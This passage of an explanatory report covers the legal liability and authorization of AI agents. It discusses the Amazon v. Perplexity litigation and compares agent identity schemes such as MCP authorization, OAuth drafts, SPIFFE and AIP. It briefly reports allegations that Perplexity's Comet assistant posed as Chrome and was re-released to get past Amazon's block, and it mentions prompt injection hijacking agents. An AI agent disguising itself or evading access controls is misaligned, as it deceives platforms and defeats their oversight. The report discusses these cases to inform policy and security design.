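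Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, and nobody doubted whose chatbot it was. It would be harder to establish whose agent had acted if the agent were using another company's service. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal had no reason to divide responsibility between the airline and whoever supplied the software.

California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though it can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Courts still have to decide which of the people and companies behind an agent are liable.

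### Amazon v. Perplexity

Alice's mail provider allows her agent to use her account. But Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity to keep out its agent, which Amazon's customers have authorized to act for them. The dispute is over whether a customer's permission is enough when the platform objects, and whether the agent must identify itself.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) traces the dispute with Perplexity to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. This could make it difficult for customers to return goods. Kaba says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had agreed on terms.

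In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop in the customer's own Amazon account. Amazon noticed it that August. Kaba alleges that Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome browser, that Perplexity refused to change this, and that when Amazon blocked the assistant, Perplexity released within 24 hours a version that got past the block.

The letter, dated 31 October 2025, demanded that Comet identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Kaba argued that a shop needs to recognise agents to monitor them and protect customers' data, and cited reports that prompt injection could hijack Comet. He also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option.

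Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law. In its complaint, Amazon called Comet's activity a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

Perplexity called this bullying and said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", in a post quoted by CX Dive. It argued that customers may choose a software assistant to act for them, just as they may choose a person. It also said that customers' login details stay on their own devices, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. The law firm Jones Day (2026) writes that Perplexity saw the suit as an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

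On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Search Engine Journal. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required the company to destroy data it had collected there through Comet.

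Chesney relied on a 2016 ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had kept accessing Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop, and the appeals court held that this was unauthorised access. On this reading, a customer can't give an outsider permission that the platform has withdrawn.

The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, paused it in March, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

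On 4 August the three judges chose a different analogy and cancelled the injunction. They reasoned that Comet's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't "access" a computer under the CFAA (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user accesses Amazon through their own computer, with the assistant's help. The judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim. They thought this distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*.

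The CFAA is also a criminal law, and the judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The court did not decide whether a customer's permission can override a platform's refusal, because that would have mattered only if Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges wrote that they were not establishing a "new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. They added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

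Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Perplexity's success depended on the facts about how Comet works, so a finding that the court was misled about them could reopen the question of who accessed Amazon. This is the latest reported step in the case. As of December 2026, Perplexity is no longer under the injunction, but the lawsuit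 continues.

Amazon can also block agents without a court order. The day before the new filing, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that credentials go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Meta began signing some Muse requests about three weeks after the block.

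### Where the ruling leaves users and platforms

The appeals court's reasoning protects Perplexity by treating the customer as the one who acts, which may expose the customer. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Amazon's rules on agents make a contract claim plausible. An article published by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quotes the rules as applying to people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent" and argues that if anybody is breaking them, it's the customers. Amazon would gain little from suing its own shoppers, but it could close their accounts.

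The ruling may not protect agents that work differently. Comet runs in a browser on the customer's computer, but Alice's agent runs on its operator's servers. If her agent shopped at Amazon, the requests would come from those servers, which looks more like *Power Ventures*. Goldman likewise expects courts to examine how each provider helps its users, and warns that at some undefined point the provider will become the legally relevant actor. So two agents could do the same errand with the same permission, and only one provider might be liable.

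No court in the case has held that every agent must identify itself. Amazon's terms require it, but whether those terms bind Perplexity is a question for the contract claims. Amazon's argument for identification is good on accountability, but identification also makes it easy for a shop to block a competitor's agent. Amazon sells advertising and designs its pages to influence what people buy, so it has commercial as well as security reasons to keep agents out.

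Separating the duty to identify an agent from the power to refuse it would help. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares three arrangements. If the platform decides whether to allow an agent, it can protect its systems, but users and agent providers will invest less in tools that the platform could shut out at any time. If users decide, agent providers may spend too little on safety because other people bear some of the harm.

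Zhang and Xu prefer certification. An agent would have to prove that its user had authorised it and could revoke its access, that others could audit its actions, and that it limited its requests and use of data. A platform could refuse an agent that failed the test, but couldn't refuse a certified one merely for being automated. The proposal is sensible, though a certifier would have to be independent enough to resist both platforms and agent companies. Zhang and Xu support it with an economic model and simulations, which they don't present as estimates for any real dispute.

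### Duties to keep records and name people

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is the clearest example of a legal duty to keep logs, but the duty covers only agents that count as "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

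Article 26 also requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An investigator would therefore have somebody to question, but the Act doesn't make that person liable for whatever the system does. Article 12 doesn't require a log to show who delegated authority to an agent, though for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the log must identify the people who checked the results.

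These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to make humans "meaningfully accountable" for agents, but it is voluntary.

An agent that moves meetings and sends emails would not normally count as high-risk under the European Act. The operator may therefore have deleted its records by the time the attendee complains, unless another law or a contract requires it to keep them.

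## How current agent identity schemes compare

Alice needs a credential that covers one meeting and six attendees, names the agent using it, and stops working when she withdraws it. Standards groups, companies and researchers have proposed several schemes for issuing such credentials to agents. Some prove which program is making a request, some record which user it acts for, and a few let one agent pass authority to another.

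### Seven properties of sharing

Marc Stiegler, who worked on capability systems, listed seven properties that people rely on when they share things in the physical world. Bucci and colleagues judge online systems by these properties and think the systems don't fully support them.

| Property | What it requires | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Alice can delegate without undue delay | Her agent waits until Monday for an administrator to approve a translator |
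| Attenuated | She can share part of her permissions | The translation agent gets her whole mailbox so that it can send one email |
| Chained | Recipients can delegate what they have received | The drafting agent can't delegate, so it lends out its own token |
| Composable | One request can use permissions from different sources | An agent may read Alice's report and write to Bob's folder, but can't copy the report there in one request |
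| Revocable | She can withdraw a delegation | She has to change her password to stop one agent |
| Accountable | Each delegator can assign a responsible party | The log shows only Alice, whoever sent the email |
| Cross-organisation | Delegation works between organisations that don't trust each other or share information | The translation company can't help until it has an account with Alice's employer |

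The list measures how well a scheme shares authority. It doesn't cover whether Alice understands what she is approving, or whether a malicious invitation can hijack her agent. Composability can also create confused deputies, so Bucci and colleagues want people to be able to combine permissions on purpose, with enough friction to prevent accidents.

### Schemes that extend OAuth

The Model Context Protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (2026), apply the authorization-code flow to MCP servers, which connect agents to tools. If the agent's software contacts a calendar MCP server without a token, the server refuses the request and points the software to an authorization server. Alice logs in there and approves the request, and the authorization server issues the software a token for that one MCP server. The MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it.

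Authorization is optional in MCP, however, and under its rules developers should not use this flow for servers that an agent starts on the user's own computer and talks to directly. Those servers should instead take credentials from the computer's environment, so an agent on Alice's laptop may still depend on a long-lived key stored there.

The rules also tend to widen tokens over time. When an agent lacks a permission, the server should reply with the scopes the operation needs. The agent's software then requests those scopes plus all those it requested before. This keeps Alice from losing permissions halfway through a task, but each new kind of operation adds to the token, and nothing removes scopes the agent no longer needs. If the server doesn't specify scopes at the start, the software should request all those on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what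 basic functions need, but whether it does depends on the developer who writes it.

Authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) identifies the client software and has no rules for sub-agents. It still assumes that a person with a browser is there to consent, according to the protocol's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), updated on 16 November. The maintainers are forming a working group on agent identity and have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

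*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way to name the agent when the user is asked for consent. The agent's software adds a field called `requested_actor` to its request, so the authorization server can show the user which agent wants access. When the software exchanges its authorization code for a token, it also presents a credential that authenticates the agent. The authorization server checks this credential and issues a token that names both the user and the agent, so the resource server can verify both. Ordinary token exchange doesn't guarantee this. The draft was an individual proposal without a working group's backing, and it expired on 26 February 2026.

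*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a grant designed mainly for workplaces. Many employers use an identity provider, a service where staff log in once to reach all their work applications. When Alice logs in to the meeting agent this way, the identity provider gives the agent's software a signed statement of who she is. The software sends the statement back and requests a grant addressed to the mail provider's authorization server. The identity provider checks the request against the employer's policy and signs the grant. The mail provider's authorization server then applies its own rules and issues an access token, and the resource server has to check only that token.

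Alice never sees a consent screen for her mail because her employer has already decided whether to allow access. This spares her some prompts but leaves no record that she personally approved anything. The mail provider and the agent's software must both trust the same identity provider. A grant must name Alice and the client software, and may name an agent in an `act` claim, but the draft doesn't define how to check the agent's credential or when to include that claim. The OAuth working group has adopted the draft. The revision of 21 May 2026 was due to expire on 22 November.

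Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), is meant to combine such pieces into one design covering access across organisations, company policy, evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several hops. The first version appeared on 6 July 2026 and will expire in early January 2027 unless renewed.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, early 2025) proposes a framework with three tokens. The user's identity provider issues an ordinary identity token for the user, and a second token describes the agent. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do for the user and for how long. The receiving service checks that the three belong together. The framework leaves many details to later standards.

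### Identities for running programs

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, identifies running programs rather than users. The operator runs a server that issues an identity after software on the machine checks facts about the process, such as which container it runs in. The process then receives a short-lived certificate or signed token with a name such as `spiffe://operator.example/meeting-agent`. A service that receives this credential checks its signature against the operator's public keys. This shows that the operator's systems issued the credential to the process, but not that the process is working for Alice or what it may do for her.

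In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production, so it works for ordinary software. Prakash considers it unsuitable for short-lived agents because certificates take too long to issue, but gives no timings and is proposing a rival scheme. NIST names SPIFFE as one of the existing mechanisms that suit agents inside companies. An operator could find out whether SPIFFE is too slow for its own systems by measuring how long a new agent waits for its certificate.

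WIMSE, short for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, extends this approach to programs that call each other across different systems. One draft applies it to agents through a credential that binds an agent's identity to its owner's, so a service can verify both. Prakash notes that this binding covers two parties but not a longer chain of delegation. In August 2026, NIST still described WIMSE as an emerging standard.

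Transaction tokens preserve information about a request as it passes through a company's internal services. For example, when Alice's request reaches the mail provider, the provider's token service issues a short-lived signed token that records who made the request and what it was for. Each internal service checks the signature and passes the token on. A draft for agents, at revision 04 when Prakash cited it in early 2026, adds fields for the agent and the principal it acts for.

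NIST expects transaction tokens to help narrow authority as services pass it along. But Prakash finds no rules for narrowing in the draft for agents and says that each service gets the same authority as the one before. Both can be right if the token supplies facts about the request and each service decides what to refuse. For example, a mail service could refuse to delete messages because the token shows that Alice asked to send one, but the company would have to write that rule.

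### A credential that agents can narrow themselves

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets an agent pass on a narrower version of its authority without contacting an authorization server. It uses a simple signed token for a single agent. For longer chains, it uses a token made of blocks, based on the existing Biscuit format.

A person's system signs the first block, which sets the permitted operations, a spending limit, the maximum number of delegations and an expiry time. To delegate, an agent adds a block that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason, and signs it with its own key. The last agent can add a block recording the result. The receiving server gets each signer's public key from a web domain or from the agent's identifier, and checks every signature and limit.

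Unlike a macaroon, an AIP token identifies who added each restriction. A server can also check an AIP token with only public keys, whereas checking a macaroon requires the secret key, which the server could use to forge one.

In the table, "yes" means the specification guarantees the property, "depends" means it varies by deployment, and "no" means it is absent.

| Scheme | Dynamic | Attenuated | Chained | Composable | Revocable | Accountable | Cross-organisation | Status |
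|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP authorization | Depends | Depends | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Current version, July 2026 |
| OAuth draft for agents acting for users | Depends | Depends | No | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Expired February 2026 |
| Identity assertion grant | Depends | Depends | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Working-group draft, May 2026 |
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | No | No | No | No | No | Depends | Depends | SPIFFE in use, WIMSE emerging |
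| Transaction tokens for agents | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | Depends | Depends | No | Draft, early 2026 |
| Authenticated delegation | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Research framework, 2025 |
| AIP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Research prototype, 2026 |

SPIFFE and WIMSE do badly because they supply only identities and leave permissions to another system. Transaction tokens are dynamic and chained only within one company. The composable column is empty because each scheme is designed for one credential with one line of authority per request. An agent that needs Alice's report and Bob's folder has to make two requests and keep the two permissions apart itself, which is how confused deputies arise.

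Prakash also compares AIP with its rivals, on a different set of seven properties that includes public-key verification and support for several protocols. AIP has all seven, and no rival has more than four. The list leaves out revocation and composability, and AIP is weak on both. Prakash is also too harsh on OAuth, saying it keeps no record of the original chain after a token exchange. The token-exchange standard allows nested `act` claims, which can record the chain, although servers don't have to include them.

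### The translation agent under two schemes

Suppose Alice uses the meeting agent at work, and it wants a translation agent at another company to send the French email to Claire and Denis. With the identity assertion grant, the employer's identity provider controls access:

1. Alice logs in to the meeting agent through the identity provider, which sends the operator's software a signed statement of who she is.
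2. The software exchanges this statement for a grant addressed to the mail provider. The identity provider first checks that the employer allows the software to send mail for her.
3. The mail provider's authorization server matches the grant to her mailbox and issues the software an access token.
4. The meeting agent can't simply hand the grant to the translation agent, because it names the operator's software as the client. The translation company would have to register with the identity provider and the mail provider, and Alice would have to log in to its service too.

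An agent that needs a translation now won't wait for that. It will probably send the text to the translation company, get the French version back and email it using its own token. The advantage is that the translation agent never gets access to Alice's mail, but the mail provider's log won't show that another company wrote the text.

With AIP, the meeting agent can delegate directly. The token that reaches the mail provider might contain:

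```text
Block 0   signed by:  Alice's system at employer.example
          to:         meeting agent
          allows:     edit events, send mail
          limits:     2 delegations, expires 10:43

Block 1   signed by:  meeting agent
          to:         translation agent at translator.example
          allows:     send mail
          limits:     recipients Claire and Denis
          reason:     French version of the meeting notice
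```

1. Alice's system signs block 0 and gives it to the meeting agent.
2. The meeting agent adds block 1 and sends the token to the translation agent. Neither agent has to contact the employer or the mail provider first.
3. The translation agent sends its email request to the mail provider with the token attached.
4. The mail provider checks the two signatures, the expiry time and the number of delegations. It also confirms that block 1 doesn't allow anything that block 0 doesn't, and that the email goes only to Claire and Denis.

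The mail provider can now identify both agents in its log, and the translation company never needed an account. But AIP's ready-made rules cover only tools, spending, the number of delegations and time. To enforce the limit on recipients, the operator would have to write a rule, and the mail provider would have to supply the addresses for the rule to check.

The mail provider also needs a reason to accept block 0. The signature proves that a key at employer.example signed it, but not that this key has any authority over Alice's mailbox. The provider must have linked the key to the mailbox in advance, much as it must trust the identity provider in the other scheme. Prakash makes the same objection to decentralised identifiers, another way for parties to create their own verifiable names, because a service still needs an outside reason to trust them.

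The schemes also differ in how Alice or her employer can stop the translation agent. If Alice changes her mind 25 minutes before the AIP token expires, an agent making two calls a second could make 3,000 more unless the mail provider checks a list of revoked keys. AIP makes such lists optional, and its software doesn't enforce them. With the identity assertion grant, an access token may also keep working until it expires, but the employer can stop the identity provider from issuing new grants, and can do so for all staff at once.

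### What the tests of AIP measured

Prakash built AIP in Rust and Python and measured the time it adds. Checking a single-agent token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. In a test where one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or less than 0.1%.

That test had only ten runs, and everything except the model ran on one computer. The figures therefore don't include the time a server would need to fetch a public key from another company's website, which could easily take longer than all the other checks. A server could store the key for next time, but it would then have to check whether the key's owner had replaced it.

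Longer chains make the token bigger. In the Python version, a token with $d$ delegations takes up roughly

$$444 + 350d \text{ bytes}$$

An AIP token with five delegations is about 2.2 kilobytes. Prakash gives 8 kilobytes as the limit for the part of a web request that contains the token, which leaves room for about 22 delegations. AIP allows only three by default, so size is unlikely to be a problem.

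Prakash also tried six kinds of attack, 100 times each. AIP blocked all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens blocked four of the six kinds.

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the permissions | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delegate more times than allowed | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Use an expired token | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pass off a token signed with the wrong key | Blocked | Blocked |
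| Delegate without giving a reason | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Alter the token | Blocked | Blocked |

These results show that the software enforces its own rules, but the figure of 600 overstates how much was tested. Repeating the same attack on a fixed check should give the same result every time, so this is closer to six tests. The ordinary tokens failed twice because they had no fields for the number of delegations or the reason, but a developer could add them. AIP requires a reason, but an agent could satisfy that rule by writing "task".

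None of the attacks involved prompt injection or a stolen signing key. Prakash acknowledges that AIP can't stop an agent from misusing permissions it has. If Alice's token allowed email to any address, AIP would have accepted the message that leaked her attendee list.

Another weakness is that the spending limit applies to each token separately. The server doesn't add up what agents have spent, so the operator has to track the total. An agent with a 50-cent limit could give ten helpers 50 cents each, and all ten tokens would be valid even though together they allow $5. Prakash hasn't tested AIP in production or against a real OAuth 2.1 system, and lists the OAuth comparison as a next step.

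### Adoption in 2026

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. Automated systems can download the same kit many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users, and it doesn't show how many servers check tokens. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. The scan predates the current rules, but authorization is still optional under them.

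The identity assertion grant has the clearest support from companies. In June 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project declared Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension based on the grant, stable. An administrator chooses which MCP servers employees may use, and those servers connect automatically when an employee logs in. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also support it. Seven services supported it at launch: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

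One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* had set up 2,000 employees through Okta. This is useful evidence that the extension works in a large company, though it comes from a product announcement. The specification is labelled "stable", but Okta (2026) still called the Claude rollout a beta programme. The announcements show that companies want fewer consent prompts and more central control, but not that anyone can now trace an action through several agents, which the underlying draft leaves undefined.

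### NIST's project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is running a project called Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization. The project grew out of a February 2026 concept paper and aims to show how companies can apply existing security standards to agents, and where they need more guidance.

The project is at an early stage. In its August post, NIST promised more blog posts, an online resource hub and publications on adopting identity standards, starting with a post on the principles behind durable agent designs. It didn't announce a finished design or choose one of the schemes above. Companies can meanwhile use NISTIR 8587, a separate NIST draft on managing tokens.

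### Extending identity standards or using capabilities

NIST wants to build agent security on the identity standards that companies already use, and South takes a similar view in the OpenID Foundation's white paper. The best argument for this is that agents mostly repeat old mistakes that already have remedies. Companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work at only one service, and DPoP can tie those tokens to a key. Klue needed no new protocol to delete a credential left over from an abandoned prototype. A company that replaced its identity system would also have to retrain its administrators and rebuild its audits while its agents kept running.

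The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project said in an August 2026 post that it also wanted servers to recognise agents through existing standards instead of "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens".

Bucci and colleagues think services should stop asking who is calling and instead ask, "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?" Their best argument is that an agent's identity is useful only if the service already has a rule for it. Alice's mail provider has no rule for a translation agent that started four seconds ago at a company it has never dealt with. It could create an account for every such agent, which is impractical, or let the agent use Alice's identity, which is impersonation. If the agent instead presents a chain of permissions that leads back to Alice, the provider can check the chain without knowing the agent.

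Capabilities can also prevent some confused-deputy attacks, but not if an agent has one permission for many files and names the file it wants separately from that permission. Bucci and colleagues recommend that the agent first delegate to itself a permission for only that file and then use it in the request.

They also doubt that a language model can keep the secrets that capabilities depend on, but OAuth tokens are secrets too, so this isn't a reason to prefer either approach.

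The two sides overlap. Bucci and colleagues list OAuth 2.1 among the delegation technologies suitable for agents, and they accept token exchange as a way to delegate without delay. Prakash presents AIP as an addition to MCP's use of OAuth, in which OAuth authenticates the connection and AIP authenticates the chain of delegation. Rich Authorization Requests already allow an OAuth token to describe a single action on a single event, which is close to what a capability does.

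People still disagree about whether an agent should need a central server's permission to pass on its authority. An employer has good reasons to require this, because the server can apply company policy, record each delegation and refuse later ones. The requirement is harder to meet when agents from several companies work together for a few minutes and no single server has authority over them all. Capabilities would help most in that situation, but they are also hardest to adopt there, because every service that receives one has to accept the new format.

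Alice's mail provider could combine the two approaches. Its authorization server would ask for her consent as it does now, but issue a credential that her agents could narrow and pass on by themselves. The authorization server would still have to publish which credentials had been withdrawn, and the mail server would have to check that list before sending anything. The provider would still control initial access to her mailbox, and the meeting agent could bring in a translator without waiting for an administrator.
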